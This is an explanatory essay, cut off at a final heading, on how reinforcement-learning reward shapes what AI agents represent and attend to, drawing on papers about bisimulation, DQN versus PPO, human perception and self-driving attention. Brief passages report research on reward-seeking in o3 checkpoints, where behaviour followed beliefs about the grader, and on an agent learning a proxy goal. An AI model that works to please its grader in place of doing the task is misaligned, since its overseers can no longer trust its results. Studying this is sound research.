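# How reward shapes what AI agents notice and misperceive

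## What it means for reward to change what an agent perceives

Reinforcement learning trains an artificial agent by scoring what it does. A scoring rule turns the result of the agent's behaviour into a number, and a learning algorithm adjusts the agent so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. The score also affects what the agent perceives, because the agent has to pick up something about its surroundings to act well in them. Most discussion of the method concerns only what the agent learns to do. Two agents with the same camera can learn to distinguish different things because their training rewarded different results.

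A robot that picks apples might earn one point for every ripe apple it drops in the basket and lose a tenth of a point for every unripe one. These points are its *reward*. Its *policy* is the rule that turns a camera image into an arm movement, and in practice it is a neural network with many adjustable weights. Most of what the robot does earns nothing directly. Driving to the next tree scores zero, but it is worth doing if ripe apples hang there. A *value function* estimates the total reward that will follow from a given situation. The philosopher Julia Haas, in *Reinforcement learning*, makes the same distinction with coffee. Grinding the beans is not a reward in itself, but it has expected value because it leads to a cup of coffee.

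Between the camera and the arm, the network encodes the image as a pattern of internal activity, its *representation*. The robot's *learned objective* is what it actually pursues after training, which may differ from what the grower intended. If every ripe apple in the training orchard was red, a policy that goes after red things scores as well as one that goes after ripe things. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a well-known case in which a game-playing agent was rewarded for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run right.

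### Reward changes the weights

In REINFORCE, one of the simplest learning algorithms, the adjustment after an action is

Δθ = α · G · ∇θ log πθ(a | s)

Here θ stands for the network's weights, πθ(a | s) for the probability that the policy gives to action a in situation s, G for the reward that followed, and α for a small step size. The gradient term is the direction of weight change that makes that action more likely. G scales the change, and a negative G reverses its direction. Reward is therefore used in the update but is not an input to the policy, which receives only s.

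This is why perceptual habits outlast the reward that produced them. When training stops, the weights stay the same. The robot could work a whole season with the scoring disconnected and still respond to red patches as strongly as before. Benabdelouahad, Hacini and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Conditioned Attention*, found something similar in simulated cars. They measured attention weight, the share of a fixed total that a network layer assigns to each part of its input. One agent's reward included, among other additions, a penalty for coming close to a collision. In 16 of 26 traffic scenes, the trained agent gave other vehicles more attention weight during calm driving than an agent without those additions did. The gap was present from the first moment, before any danger appeared.

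In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alex Turner (2022) argued that training an agent with reward does not imply that the agent wants reward. Turner imagines a person who presses a reward button whenever a robot puts trash in a can. Each press strengthens the computations running at the time, such as recognising trash, reaching for it and dropping it in. None of them needs to be about reward. If the robot later works out that the button exists, pressing it would appeal to an agent that already cared about reward, but training has so far reinforced dealing with trash.

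Turner argues that selecting for high reward need not produce agents that aim at high reward, because it selects just as strongly for anything that goes along with reward in training. If the goal is always the only red object, selection for reward is also selection for reaching red objects. Similarly, evolution selected for genetic fitness, but people mostly pursue other things. Reward can therefore train an agent to detect red apples very well without making it care about points.

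Turner limited the essay to policy-gradient methods that adjust the policy directly and learn no explicit model of the environment, but critics dispute the claim even for these methods. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a forum discussion, reports that the writer gwern holds the opposite view for a broad range of algorithms. One argument in the discussion uses a task in which the rewarded option sometimes switches. A policy that learns to give up on an option after five failures may have weights equivalent to a model of the environment, including a running estimate of whether a switch has occurred, and an inner procedure that picks the most rewarding option. The learned policy would then have reward as a goal, even though the algorithm that trained it has no concept of reward as a goal.

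In newer work on language models, Højmark and colleagues, at OpenAI and Apollo Research, took checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 model that included no safety training. They fine-tuned two copies of each checkpoint on invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader (whatever scores the model's output) preferred a certain coding style and another authority preferred the opposite style. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. The difference in how often the two copies used the style measures how far behaviour follows beliefs about the grader, and it grew from early to late checkpoints. This does not show that the model is what Turner calls a "reward optimizer", which would reliably choose getting reward without doing the task over doing the task without getting reward. The method does not distinguish between wanting approval for its own sake and wanting it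 as a means to something else. Language models also have a concept of reward from their training text before reinforcement learning begins, a complication that Turner noted but did not analyse. Reward need not become an agent's goal, but these results are a reason not to assume that it never does.

### Five ways to "see ripe apples everywhere"

Suppose the grower complains that the trained robot sees ripe apples everywhere. The complaint fits at least five different changes in the machine.

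The robot's reward is the same for a ripe apple whether or not the skin has scab, a fungal disease, so its network may encode scabbed and clean fruit in the same way. If it does, no later stage of processing can recover the difference. This goes further than failing to report the difference, which can happen even when the information is still present. In *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness*, Nartker, Firestone and colleagues (2025) flashed an unexpected red line at people who were judging the arms of a cross. About 29% said they had noticed nothing unusual. When asked to guess which side the line had been on, 64% of those people were right, where chance would give 50%, so as a group they still had some information about the line.

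Alternatively, the robot may still distinguish everything it used to but give some inputs extra weight, so that a red patch at the edge of the image affects the arm's movement more than a ladder in the middle. The patch then has more *salience* than the ladder, where salience is the degree to which an input influences processing compared with the other inputs present. If a layer divides a fixed total of attention among its inputs, giving more to the apples leaves less for the ladder.

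A third possibility is that reward lowers the robot's threshold for reporting. The robot represents colour as accurately as before but calls an apple ripe on less evidence. Psychologists distinguish *sensitivity*, how well an observer can tell two kinds of input apart, from the *criterion*, how much evidence the observer requires before saying that something is there. *Predictions and rewards affect decision-making but not subjective experience* (Sánchez-Fuenzalida et al., 2023) illustrates the difference with a person trying to detect a faint light in a dark room. If every miss carries a large penalty, the person reports the light more often, both when it is there and when it isn't. Sensitivity has not changed, and the extra reports leave open whether the person also *sees* the light more often.

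An agent can also misjudge what its camera cannot show. A robot that plans ahead has to guess what hangs on the far side of the tree, and it may overestimate, so that it keeps driving round to bare branches. Its image processing may be perfect, but its beliefs are biased toward good outcomes. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the term "feasibility delusions" for a related failure, in which a planning agent misjudges whether it can reach its own targets. The parallel is loose because poor generalization can cause such misjudgements without any influence from reward.

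Finally, the robot may give a false description in its reasoning. Suppose it has a language model that writes out its reasons before the arm moves, and the model writes "this apple is fully red" about an apple that the robot's own image encoding registers as green. *Faithful-MR1* (2026) gives a real example from Vision-SR1, a vision-language model, which takes in images and text together. In a geometry problem, Vision-SR1 correctly stated that an angle was 55°, but then used 125° for the same angle in its derivation and did not recover. This one case does not show that reward was responsible.

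The grower could not tell most of these apart by looking only at the basket. A lower threshold and extra weight on red would both deliver too many unripe apples, but they would need different fixes.

### Wrong by what standard?

None of the five is automatically an error, as the threshold shows. If a robot gains one point for picking a ripe apple and loses a tenth of a point for picking an unripe one, an apple with a one-in-ten chance of being ripe is worth picking, because the expected gain is 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.01 points. (The break-even chance is one in eleven.) A policy that treats such apples as ripe earns as much reward as it can and is wrong about nine in ten of them. This is usually misperception if the policy's output is a statement about the apple, but if the output is only a decision to pick, the robot may hold an accurate estimate of 10% and be making no error.

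Whether the biased policy serves the grower depends on how well the reward matches the grower's actual costs. If an unripe apple really costs a tenth of what a ripe one brings in, the policy serves the grower well. If one unripe apple spoils a crate, the engineers set the penalty too low, and the robot serves the grower badly even though it earns as much reward as it can.

The different uses of "misperception" rely on different standards. A belief about the far side of the tree can be judged by whether it is true or well calibrated, regardless of the reward it earns. A description in the robot's reasoning can also be judged by whether it is true, and by whether it matches the robot's own representation. Lost distinctions and extra weight are not claims, so they can't be true or false. Failing to encode scab is a fault only relative to some purpose, such as selling the fruit for eating rather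 than for cider. Extra weight is a fault only if it reduces reward or defeats what the designer wanted.

Haas thinks that reward challenges the usual philosophical view that truth is the only standard for perception. The evidence comes from binocular rivalry, which occurs when each eye receives a different picture and experience alternates between them. When experimenters attach a reward to one picture, people tend to see that one first or for longer. Haas concludes that perception produces representations for the sake of action, and not only to represent the world accurately. This may well be correct, but rivalry is an easy case for it, because both pictures are really there and no single percept captures both. Reward therefore affects which picture people see when accuracy doesn't favor either one. Evidence that reward made people see something against clear evidence would be a stronger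 challenge to the traditional view.

### What would show that reward did it

The cleanest comparison is between agents that differ only in reward, with the same architecture, training data, starting weights and learning algorithm. The algorithm is easy to overlook, but it can also change an agent's representations. In *Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL*, Halvagal, Lee and Chung (2026) trained two networks with the same inputs, and the same design up to the output layers, to solve the same maze. Both succeeded, but one learned by estimating value and the other mainly by adjusting its policy directly, and their representations grouped the maze's positions differently. Reward did not cause this difference, but an experimenter who had changed reward along with the algorithm could easily have attributed it to reward.

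Both agents should then receive identical inputs. An agent's actions partly determine what its camera records, so a robot that drives toward red trees will get more red in its images. Playing the same recorded images through both networks avoids this problem. Benabdelouahad and colleagues acknowledge that their calm-driving comparison does not meet this condition, since the two cars steered differently and so met different situations. The gap at the first moment is less affected, because each run began after a second of replayed recording and the two networks should still have been receiving the same scene.

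Another method is to change the input and watch the behaviour. If recolouring a green apple red makes the robot reach for it, the policy depends on colour. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, did this with an agent for Amidar, an Atari game resembling Pac-Man. When they replaced the score shown on the screen with random numbers, the agent did worse, typically because it died early, so its play depended on digits that a human player could ignore. They preferred altering the state of the game to smearing pixels, because a doctored image may be unlike anything in the network's training. A clumsy intervention can also change several things at once, as when moving an apple changes its shading as well as its position.

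Attention weights are only indirect evidence, because they record how a layer divides its input and not what later layers do with it. In *Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models*, Mann, Saravanan and colleagues (2026) found that how sharply three models focused their attention had almost no relation to whether their answers were correct. Yet hiding the most-attended image patches cut accuracy by 8 to 11 percentage points in two of the models. Saliency maps, which estimate from outside a network how much each part of an input affected its output, are also indirect evidence. In the Amidar test, they highlighted the score about as strongly as before while the agent's play got worse.

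Sensitivity and criterion need separate measurements. The number of ripe apples the robot finds rises both when it discriminates better and when it simply says "ripe" more often, so the experimenter also has to count the unripe apples it calls ripe. Even with both counts, a shift in criterion can come from seeing or from deciding. Sánchez-Fuenzalida and colleagues found that a visual illusion and a change in payoffs both shifted people's criterion for calling a line long, but only the illusion changed the length that people drew when asked to reproduce what they had seen. With a robot, engineers can check whether the network's encoding of a green apple has changed, or only the point at which it calls the apple ripe.

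## How reward decides what an agent's internal representation keeps

A good representation leaves out much of what an agent's sensors record. In *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Echchahed and Castro (2025) give the example of a self-driving car, which can detect the colour of buildings and the kind of trees along the road but needs information about traffic lights and pedestrians. They note that too much information in a representation slows learning, while too little stops the agent from reaching the best policy. Reward determines much of what the representation can safely leave out, and in simple tasks researchers can work out exactly what that is.

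### When two situations count as the same

The basic tool is *bisimulation*, a definition of when an agent may treat two situations as one. Situations s and t are bisimilar if, for every action a and every group C of bisimilar situations,

r(s, a) = r(t, a)

Σ P(s, a, s′) = Σ P(t, a, s′), summing over all s′ in C

Here r(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in situation s, and P(s, a, s′) is the probability that the action leads to situation s′. In two bisimilar situations, each action earns the same reward and leads to equivalent situations with equal probability. An agent that confuses the two loses no reward, because every course of action would earn the same reward in both.

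The definition refers to itself, but a simple procedure applies it. The procedure first groups situations together if each action earns the same reward in all of them. It then splits any group whose members lead to different groups, and repeats this until nothing more splits. In the orchard, scab affects neither the reward nor anything that happens next, so scabbed and clean apples stay in one group. If the grower docks half a point for scab, the apples separate at the start. On the next pass, trees full of scabbed fruit separate from trees full of clean fruit, because driving up to them leads to different apples. Then the rows that lead to those trees separate too. The penalty has therefore made it useful to distinguish places where the robot earns no reward.

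Every split in this procedure traces back to a difference in reward. If everything in the orchard gave the same reward, all situations would start in one group and stay there, however different they looked. For the same reason, if a model can earn full reward without using its image, the reward does not train it to keep information from that image.

Bisimulation is too strict for some obvious cases. Halvagal and colleagues give the example of a grid of four squares, where the agent moves up, down, left or right and earns a reward only for reaching the top-right square. The top-left and bottom-right squares seem equivalent because both are one step from the goal, but bisimulation keeps them apart because it compares the same action in both. Moving up reaches the goal from the bottom-right square but hits a wall from the top-left one. Bisimulation merges no squares in this grid.

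What's missing is permission to rename the actions. An *MDP homomorphism* (a Markov decision process, or MDP, is the standard mathematical description of such a task) grants it. It uses a relabelling g of both situations and actions that leaves the task unchanged:

P(s, a, s′) = P(g·s, g·a, g·s′) and r(s, a) = r(g·s, g·a)

For the grid, g is a flip across the diagonal that runs through the goal. It swaps the top-left square with the bottom-right one, up with right, and down with left. Moving up from the bottom-right square corresponds to moving right from the top-left square, and both moves reach the goal. Merging the two swapped squares reduces the grid from four squares to three. An agent that learns a value for each action in each square needs eight values instead of sixteen, because matching moves share a value.

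The reward's position determines which flip is allowed. If the experimenter moves the reward to the bottom-right square, the board's symmetry instead pairs the bottom-left square with the top-right one. An agent that still merged the top-left and bottom-right squares would confuse the goal with the square farthest from it, even though the walls and moves haven't changed.

### What two trained networks merged

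These definitions describe what an agent could merge without losing reward. Halvagal and colleagues looked inside trained networks to find out whether training makes them merge it. Their maze copies a branching labyrinth from research on mice, with six two-way choices on the way to the goal. The agents saw the maze from above and earned one point at the goal and nothing elsewhere.

The network that learned by estimating value used DQN, an algorithm that takes the action with the highest estimate. The other used PPO, which estimates value only to help adjust the policy. After training, the researchers recorded the activity in each layer for every position in the maze and measured how similar the patterns were between pairs of positions.

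Some pairs of positions are equivalent under a homomorphism, like the two squares in the grid. Others share only a best action. For example, the agent should go left in two corridors, but one is beside the goal and the other is far away. DQN gave similar representations to equivalent positions but not to positions that shared only a best action, while PPO did the reverse.

The likely reason is that the networks had to produce different outputs. DQN outputs values, and in this maze equivalent positions are the ones with the same value. PPO mainly outputs actions. Its network also estimated values from the same shared layers, but less accurately than DQN, so the policy seems to have influenced those layers more. Similarly, the orchard robot may need to drive straight ahead whether a tree has one ripe apple or fifty. It has to tell these trees apart if it estimates value, but not if it only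 learns what to do.

Halvagal and colleagues checked how many pairs of positions counted in both measurements, because a large overlap would make the results hard to interpret. Only 2.4% of all pairs were equivalent, and 30% shared a best action. Of the equivalent pairs, 62% also shared a best action, which explains why DQN showed some same-action similarity too. But only 5% of the pairs that shared a best action were equivalent, so PPO's grouping by action can't be a side effect of grouping by equivalence.

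DQN and PPO also differ in the data they learn from, because DQN uses a store of old experience while PPO uses only what its current policy is doing. To separate the effect of the data from that of the learning objective, the researchers trained a network with SARSA, which estimates values as DQN does but learns from current behaviour as PPO does. They used a smaller maze and retrained DQN and PPO in it for comparison. SARSA grouped equivalent positions, as DQN did, which supports the view that the objective matters more than the data. However, the researchers also gave SARSA a shaping reward based on distance to the goal, to help it learn. Equivalent positions are equally far from the goal, so this reward may have contributed to the grouping.

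In both DQN and PPO, the characteristic structure appeared before performance peaked. Similarity first rose between all pairs of positions in the maze, then stayed high only for the pairs that the algorithm went on to group. The timing alone doesn't prove that this structure caused the improvement in performance.

The information a network keeps may also affect what it can learn next. In Atari games, DQN often learned a new game somewhat better after training on another one, while PPO mostly gained nothing or did worse. DQN's score in Breakout rose from 4.15 to 5.45 after training on Space Invaders, which has the same left-right symmetry. In Pong, which has top-bottom symmetry, the same training lowered DQN's score from 11.78 to 5.89. These scores are averages over three runs. The researchers describe the link between representations and later learning as a correlation.

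Two algorithms formed quite different representations under the same reward, which limits how much reward can explain. A test with a language model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, also suggests this. When the researchers asked it to navigate a small version of the maze from a written description, it always represented positions with the same best move similarly, but equivalent positions stood out clearly only when the description was a tree diagram. Only the format of the text changed, while the reward and the weights stayed the same.

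### One boundary and two places to put it

An agent can merge situations that yield the same reward without losing any reward. If its capacity is limited, it may also have to merge situations that yield different rewards, and then reward affects which mistakes it makes.

Suppose an agent eats fruit. Fruit sizes are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and only fruit above 0.8 is edible. The agent gains one point for eating an edible fruit, loses one for eating an inedible fruit, and gets nothing for leaving a fruit alone. Its representation has room for a single boundary, so the agent registers each fruit only as small or large.

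The boundary is most accurate at 0.5. If the agent estimates each fruit's size as the middle of its category, 0.25 or 0.75, its average squared error is 0.5²/12, or about 0.021. But with this boundary, only two in five large fruits are edible, so eating one loses 0.2 points on average. The agent does best by eating nothing, which earns no points.

With the boundary at 0.8, the squared error doubles to (0.8³ + 0.2³)/12, or about 0.043. Now every large fruit is edible. One fruit in five is large, so the agent earns 0.2 points per fruit, as much as it could earn if it knew every size exactly.

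The agent with the higher boundary judges size poorly. It can't tell a fruit of size 0.1 from one of size 0.79, but it treats fruits of size 0.79 and 0.81 as different kinds of thing. The agent could make only one distinction, and reward favoured making it where the right action changes, so its poor judgement of size isn't a training failure.

### Payoffs and precision in people

People don't usually draw one sharp boundary. They represent some ranges more finely than others, and Schaffner, Bao and colleagues (2023), in *Sensory perception relies on fitness-maximizing codes*, tested whether payoffs change where that precision goes. Their theory has the form

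J(s) ∝ k · f(s)^q

where J(s) is the precision with which an observer represents an angle s, f(s) is how common that angle is, k is the amount of resources available, and q is how strongly precision follows frequency. If every mistake costs the same, the best value of q is 2. If a mistake costs the difference in value between the two options, it is 4/3, so some precision should move from common angles to rare ones. An observer represents rare angles coarsely. The options it confuses there lie further apart, and choosing the wrong one costs more.

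In the experiment, horizontal and vertical orientations were about 3.4 times as common as diagonal ones, roughly as in natural scenes. According to the formula, an observer who only wants to be right should represent horizontal and vertical orientations about 11 times as precisely as diagonal ones, while an observer who wants the most money should represent them only about 5 times as precisely.

The 86 participants saw two tilted striped patches for 0.6 seconds and chose the one closer to diagonal. In the accuracy condition, each correct choice paid 15 Swiss francs. In the reward condition, the payment depended on the angle of the chosen patch, from 1 franc for horizontal or vertical to 46 francs for a perfect diagonal. The researchers set the amounts so that typical earnings were about equal in the two conditions, and kept the difficulty at a level where participants chose correctly around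 75% of the time. Both conditions used the same mix of angles.

Discrimination near the diagonal improved more in the reward condition, as the theory predicts. When Schaffner and colleagues fitted their formula to the choices, q fell by 0.29 during reward training while k did not change, so the participants had not simply become better at the task. By the end, q was 0.38 lower in the reward condition than in the accuracy condition. This difference was in the predicted direction but only a little over half the 0.67 that would be optimal under the theory.

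These results could reflect a change in how people chose, with no change in how they saw, so the experiment also included a task with no choice between options. Before and after training, participants saw a single patch and rotated another one until it matched. After reward training, their settings became more consistent for angles near the diagonal and less consistent near horizontal and vertical. A change in criterion would not produce this pattern, because participants weren't deciding which of two patches was better.

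In a version with 61 of the participants, training took place at only two of four screen positions, and the change appeared only at those two. Early visual areas of the brain keep a map of the visual field, so Schaffner and colleagues conclude that the change happens early in processing. The evidence for this conclusion is weaker. The key comparisons in the matching task each had a probability of about 0.04 that the effect was absent or reversed, which is only suggestive. Participants might also have produced this result by learning to attend differently at the trained positions. The researchers accept that attention could be the mechanism, and argue only that it would have to act at an early stage.

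### The same test in networks

Schaffner and colleagues also trained artificial networks on the task. Each network passed its two images through an encoder that could carry only limited information, and a later part of the network made the choice. They trained some networks to minimise the number of mistakes and others to minimise the reward lost through mistakes. This is close to the clean comparison that the maze study lacks, because the networks had the same design, saw the same images and differed only in their training objective. As predicted, encoders trained for accuracy held more information about angles near horizontal and vertical, while those trained for reward held more about diagonals.

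To test whether the later layers of a network could make up for an encoder that prioritizes the wrong information, the researchers took networks trained for accuracy, froze their encoders, and retrained only the later layers for reward. These networks still lost more reward than networks trained for reward from the start, and making the later layers larger did not help. Unfreezing the encoder closed the gap. All the networks were equally accurate overall, so the ones with frozen encoders lost more reward because of which mistakes they made, not how many.

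Reward can change what an agent perceives because its encoder has limited capacity and the signal is noisy. Later stages can't recover what the encoder loses, so the encoder itself has to change. If it kept everything, reward would only need to change how the agent uses the information. The networks are a simplified case because their training used the correct answer to compute the expected cost of each choice directly, whereas most reinforcement learning agents have to discover good actions by trial and error.

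An agent should be most precise where mistakes lose the most reward, which may be some way from where reward is highest. Schaffner and colleagues calculated the best use of precision when reward is highest in the middle of a range and low at both ends, as with salt in food. Precision then dips near the peak, because two options on either side of it are worth almost the same and confusing them loses almost no reward.

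### Does useful perception end up accurate?

These results fit an older argument by the cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman and colleagues, who hold that natural selection favours useful perceptions over true ones. Dalla Riva's *Between Interface and Truth* presents their case as one about limited capacity. A perceptual system tuned to fitness merges all states of the world that are equally good for the organism, and uses its capacity for differences that matter to it. The fruit eater with its boundary at 0.8 is a small example. Such a system outcompetes one tuned to truth, which wastes capacity on differences that don't matter. Hoffman compares what we see to icons on a computer desktop, which are useful because they hide how the machine works.

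Schaffner and colleagues offer some support from biology. They reanalysed old recordings from cells in the blowfly's eye and found, without adjusting any parameters to improve the fit, that the cells' responses to contrast matched a reward-maximising code better than an accuracy-maximising one. But nobody knows how contrast relates to food for a blowfly, and they call this evidence anecdotal. They also don't go as far as Hoffman, because a brain may sacrifice some accuracy without abandoning it, and can represent both objective features and their value.

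Dalla Riva credits Anderson with the objection, from the philosopher's side of the debate, that perceiving only payoff gives an animal too little guidance. An animal with too much salt and an animal with too little are equally badly off, but they need to do opposite things. If an animal perceives only "bad", it can't tell whether to seek salt or avoid it.

Another objection is that organisms do many things with the same senses. Dalla Riva turns this into a theorem. Each task f assigns a value f(w) to every state w of the world, and the organism has to estimate that value from what it perceives. The distance between two states v and w is

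σ²(v, w) = E[(f(v) − f(w))²]

averaged over the tasks that the organism faces, with more weight on those that are more frequent or more important. If the distance is zero, merging the two states is free. If it is above zero, merging them makes the organism's estimates worse on average. An organism with enough capacity therefore does best by keeping exactly the distinctions that its tasks call for. Adding a task can create new distinctions, but it never removes an old one.

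Suppose the fruit eater has room for two boundaries. If it only eats, only the boundary at 0.8 affects its reward, and the other could go anywhere. Now suppose it also presses juice, and fruit above 0.4 is worth pressing. It should then draw its boundaries at 0.4 and 0.8, which gives a squared error of 0.011 in judging size. The lowest possible error with two boundaries is 0.009, so two unrelated uses of fruit have made the agent nearly as good at judging size as it could be, even though nobody rewarded it for that.

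This is a good reply to the claim that selection generally pushes perception away from the truth, but it proves less than it may seem to. In Dalla Riva's framework, an encoding is fully "veridical" if it gives every state its own percept, no matter which percept goes with which state. An agent that saw every size of fruit as a different colour, in random order, would qualify, although nothing in its experience would reflect that one fruit was bigger than another. By Hoffman's side's own theorem, a single payoff function almost never preserves structure such as order when there are many possible states. Both results can be true, because a payoff that varies unpredictably can give every state a different value, and so a reason to keep them all distinct, without preserving their order.

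The theorem also assumes that the encoding stays the same across tasks and only its use changes. The orientation experiment is some evidence against this assumption in people, since their precision shifted after a few hundred trials with a new payoff. If perception can adjust to each task, there is less pressure for one encoding to serve them all. The assumption fits a neural network with fixed weights better. Such a network would be in the position Hoffman describes if it were trained on one narrow reward. Training it on many different rewards should lead it to keep more of the world's structure, as far as its capacity allows.

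### Selective representations without a task reward

Reward is not the only thing that can make a representation selective. Toso, Shadunts and colleagues (2026), in *JEPA-Bisim*, started from a graded version of bisimulation, which measures how different two situations are:

d(z, z′) = |r(z) − r(z′)| + γ · W(P(·|z), P(·|z′))

The left-hand term compares rewards, and the right-hand term compares where the situations lead, using W, a distance between two probability distributions, and a discount factor γ below 1. The researchers dropped the reward term and trained an encoder on the rest, so that situations with similar futures would get similar representations.

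Without the reward term, though, the easiest way to satisfy the formula is to give every situation the same representation, since all distances are then zero. Toso and colleagues prevented this collapse with a penalty that makes the representation vary from one situation to another. They exempted the direction in which their image features varied most, because they had found that it mainly reflected the background. The researchers therefore did some of the selection themselves, by deciding in advance what was irrelevant.

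The encoder did make planning less sensitive to appearances. In a maze task, DINO-WM, an existing system, succeeded 80% of the time against a familiar background, but lost about a fifth of that success, on average, when the researchers changed the background or added moving dots. The new system succeeded 78% of the time and lost none of that success. In a block-pushing task with little training data, DINO-WM started with a 48% success rate and lost 48% of that success, while the new system started lower, at 36%, and lost 8% of its success.

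Toso and colleagues also argue that the reward term would have had a negligible effect. When they trained a reward predictor alongside the encoder, the predictor's error quickly fell almost to zero. This is weak evidence, because it shows only that the reward was easy to predict. A direct test would train the encoder with and without the reward term and compare the resulting representations.

*Learning to Perceive the World Through Control* (Bastankhah, Broderick and Eysenbach, 2026) departs further from task reward. Its agents maximise *empowerment*, which is roughly the number of different outcomes an agent can reliably bring about. The agent learns a set of behaviours called skills, and a second network predicts from the resulting situation which skill the agent used. The agent scores well when the prediction is correct. This score is a reward in the broad sense, because training uses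 it to adjust the agent, but it doesn't favour any particular outcome, such as a full basket.

Such an agent needs to represent the features it can control and those that affect what it can do. A robot can change its position. It can't change the mud on the ground, but mud affects where it can go. It can't change the colour of the sky either, and that colour has no effect on where it can go. Bastankhah and colleagues prove that an agent can reach maximum empowerment while ignoring features like the sky's colour, and that its representation will omit them if the representation carries no more information than the score requires. In their experiments, representations largely ignored irrelevant features even without this limit. They added random noise to the inputs of three simulated tasks, and the learned representation varied roughly a thousand or more times as much with the real features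 as with the noise. Agents that then trained on an ordinary reward did better with these representations than with the raw, noisy input.

They see this as an advantage over representations that depend on a reward, which can lose information that a later task needs. A robot that earns points only for apples may stop encoding whether the gate to the next field is open. If the grower later wants pears from that field, the robot has to relearn to encode it. A representation based on empowerment would keep this information, because an open gate changes where the robot can go. The guarantee that such information is kept requires strong assumptions, including that the agent observes everything and that the relevant parts of the world behave predictably.

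It also covers only rewards that depend on the features relevant to control, and ripeness may not be one of those features. If ripe and unripe apples come off the branch equally easily and handle the same way, ripeness doesn't affect what the robot can do, so a representation based on control alone could leave it out. The robot could still find and move every apple in the orchard, but without a reward it would have no reason to tell the ripe ones from the rest.

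## Experiments that change the reward and measure attention

Reward should affect what an agent gives weight to as well as what it can tell apart. Researchers have tested this by training agents on different rewards and measuring how much each part of the scene influences the agents. The most direct test is the driving study by Benabdelouahad and colleagues, though how strongly its findings support the idea depends on the details of its design.

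### One car, three rewards

The agents drive a simulated car through traffic scenes recorded on real roads. Ten times a second, an agent receives 280 *tokens*, each a short list of numbers describing one item in the scene. Of these, 200 describe points on the road, 40 describe the eight nearest vehicles over five time steps, 25 describe the traffic lights, 10 describe the planned route, and 5 describe the car itself. The network's first layer divides its attention among all 280.

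Benabdelouahad and colleagues compared three agents, which they call basic, minimal and complete. Their rewards at each time step were:

r_basic = −collision − off-road − red light

r_minimal = r_basic − 0.2 · off-route + 0.2 · progress

r_complete = r_minimal + 0.2 · comfort − 0.1 · speeding − 0.2 · max(0, 1 − TTC/1.5)

Each named event counts as 1 when it happens and 0 otherwise. TTC, the time to collision, is the number of seconds until the car would hit another vehicle if both kept their speed and direction. The TTC penalty starts at 1.5 seconds and grows to 0.2 as TTC falls to zero. The agents drove well under all three rewards, with average accuracy between 96.7% and 97.4% on the full set of validation scenes.

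The basic agent gave 7.1% of its attention to the planned route, the minimal agent 33.5% and the complete agent 16.4%. The difference between the basic and minimal agents is expected, because the basic reward function does not reward following the route. Benabdelouahad and colleagues conclude that attention to the route follows the navigation content of the reward. The minimal and complete rewards contain the same navigation terms, but the complete agent gave the route only about half as much attention as the minimal agent. The researchers attribute this drop to the near-collision penalty, which they say moved attention from the route to other vehicles and the road.

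From the minimal to the complete agent, the route's share of attention fell by 17.1 percentage points, but the share for other vehicles rose by only 1.4, from 4.2% to 5.6%. The road gained 9.4 points, and the traffic lights and the car itself gained the rest. It isn't obvious why a penalty about other vehicles would mostly raise attention to the road. The complete reward also added terms for comfort and speeding, which may explain some of the change. Training separate agents, each with one of the added terms, would show the effect of each term.

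The 7.1% is the least reliable of the three figures because it comes from only three scenes, and the basic agent crashed in two of them. The other two figures are averages over 50 scenes. An agent with about 97% accuracy overall shouldn't crash that often, so the three scenes were probably unusual. The choice of scenes also seems to affect how attention is divided. On average, the road took 63.2% of the basic agent's attention and 42.7% of the minimal agent's, but in one scene that both agents drove, it took 47.6% and 40.2%. The route has only 10 of the 280 tokens, so 7.1% is about twice the 3.6% it would get from an even division. That doesn't support Benabdelouahad and colleagues' description of the route as "nearly irrelevant".

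The comparison also appears to use one trained network per reward. All three networks started from the same random seed, but that doesn't show how much attention would vary between networks trained on the same reward. The researchers trained the complete agent themselves and got the other two from the team that built the driving framework, so the training may also have differed slightly. The twofold difference in attention to the route may well be too large to come from such variation, but the 1.4-point difference in attention to vehicles could more easily come from it.

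The same doubt applies to the complete agent's extra attention to other vehicles during calm driving. It appeared in 16 of 26 scenes, but a fair coin lands heads at least that often about one time in six. Benabdelouahad and colleagues report an average increase of 151%, but that average covers only the 16 scenes where attention rose. In one of these, it rose from 0.6% to 4.2%, an increase of more than 500%. The extra attention did not obviously make the agent safer either. The complete agent ended 8 of its 50 drives early by colliding or leaving the road, while the minimal agent ended none that way.

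### Danger within a drive and across drives

Benabdelouahad and colleagues also asked whether an agent pays more attention to other vehicles as a collision becomes more likely. For the complete agent, they found an average correlation of 0.291 within individual drives, but only 0.088 when they pooled all 3,676 time steps from the 50 scenes.

Pooling data from different scenes can hide a relationship that holds within each one. Suppose that on a motorway, risk rises from 0.1 to 0.3 and attention to vehicles rises from 8% to 10%. At a junction, risk rises from 0.6 to 0.8 and attention rises from 3% to 5%. Attention increases with risk in both places, but in the pooled data it is lower where risk is higher, because the junction has more risk and a lower baseline of attention. Calculating a separate correlation for each drive removes these differences in baseline.

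The researchers averaged the correlations by converting each one with z = arctanh(ρ), taking the mean, and converting it back, which corrects for correlations bunching up near 1 and −1. They also left out 19 scenes in which risk barely changed, since a drive with constant risk can't show whether attention follows it. The two figures therefore differ in both scenes and method, and pooling the same 31 scenes would show how much each difference contributes.

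The within-drive figure is the better measure for this question. Controlling for the number of nearby vehicles, which might be higher at dangerous moments, lowered the average correlation only from 0.262 to 0.247, so vehicle count explains little of it.

However, it provides little evidence about the effect of changing the reward. In one scene that all three agents drove, the correlation was 0.77 for both the complete and the minimal agent, and 0.99 for the basic agent, which crashed halfway through. All three rewards penalise collisions, so any of them could teach an agent to watch vehicles when danger rises.

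Benabdelouahad and colleagues think the best evidence for an effect of reward is a set of scenes where the agents reacted in opposite ways. Among 16 scenes in which the complete agent's correlation was strongly positive, the minimal agent's was negative in five, including one where the values were 0.61 and −0.39. They argue that only reward can explain this. But as in calm driving, the agents faced different situations. Choosing scenes where one agent scored high also makes the other look worse by comparison if both correlations vary partly by chance.

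### Pong with a second ball

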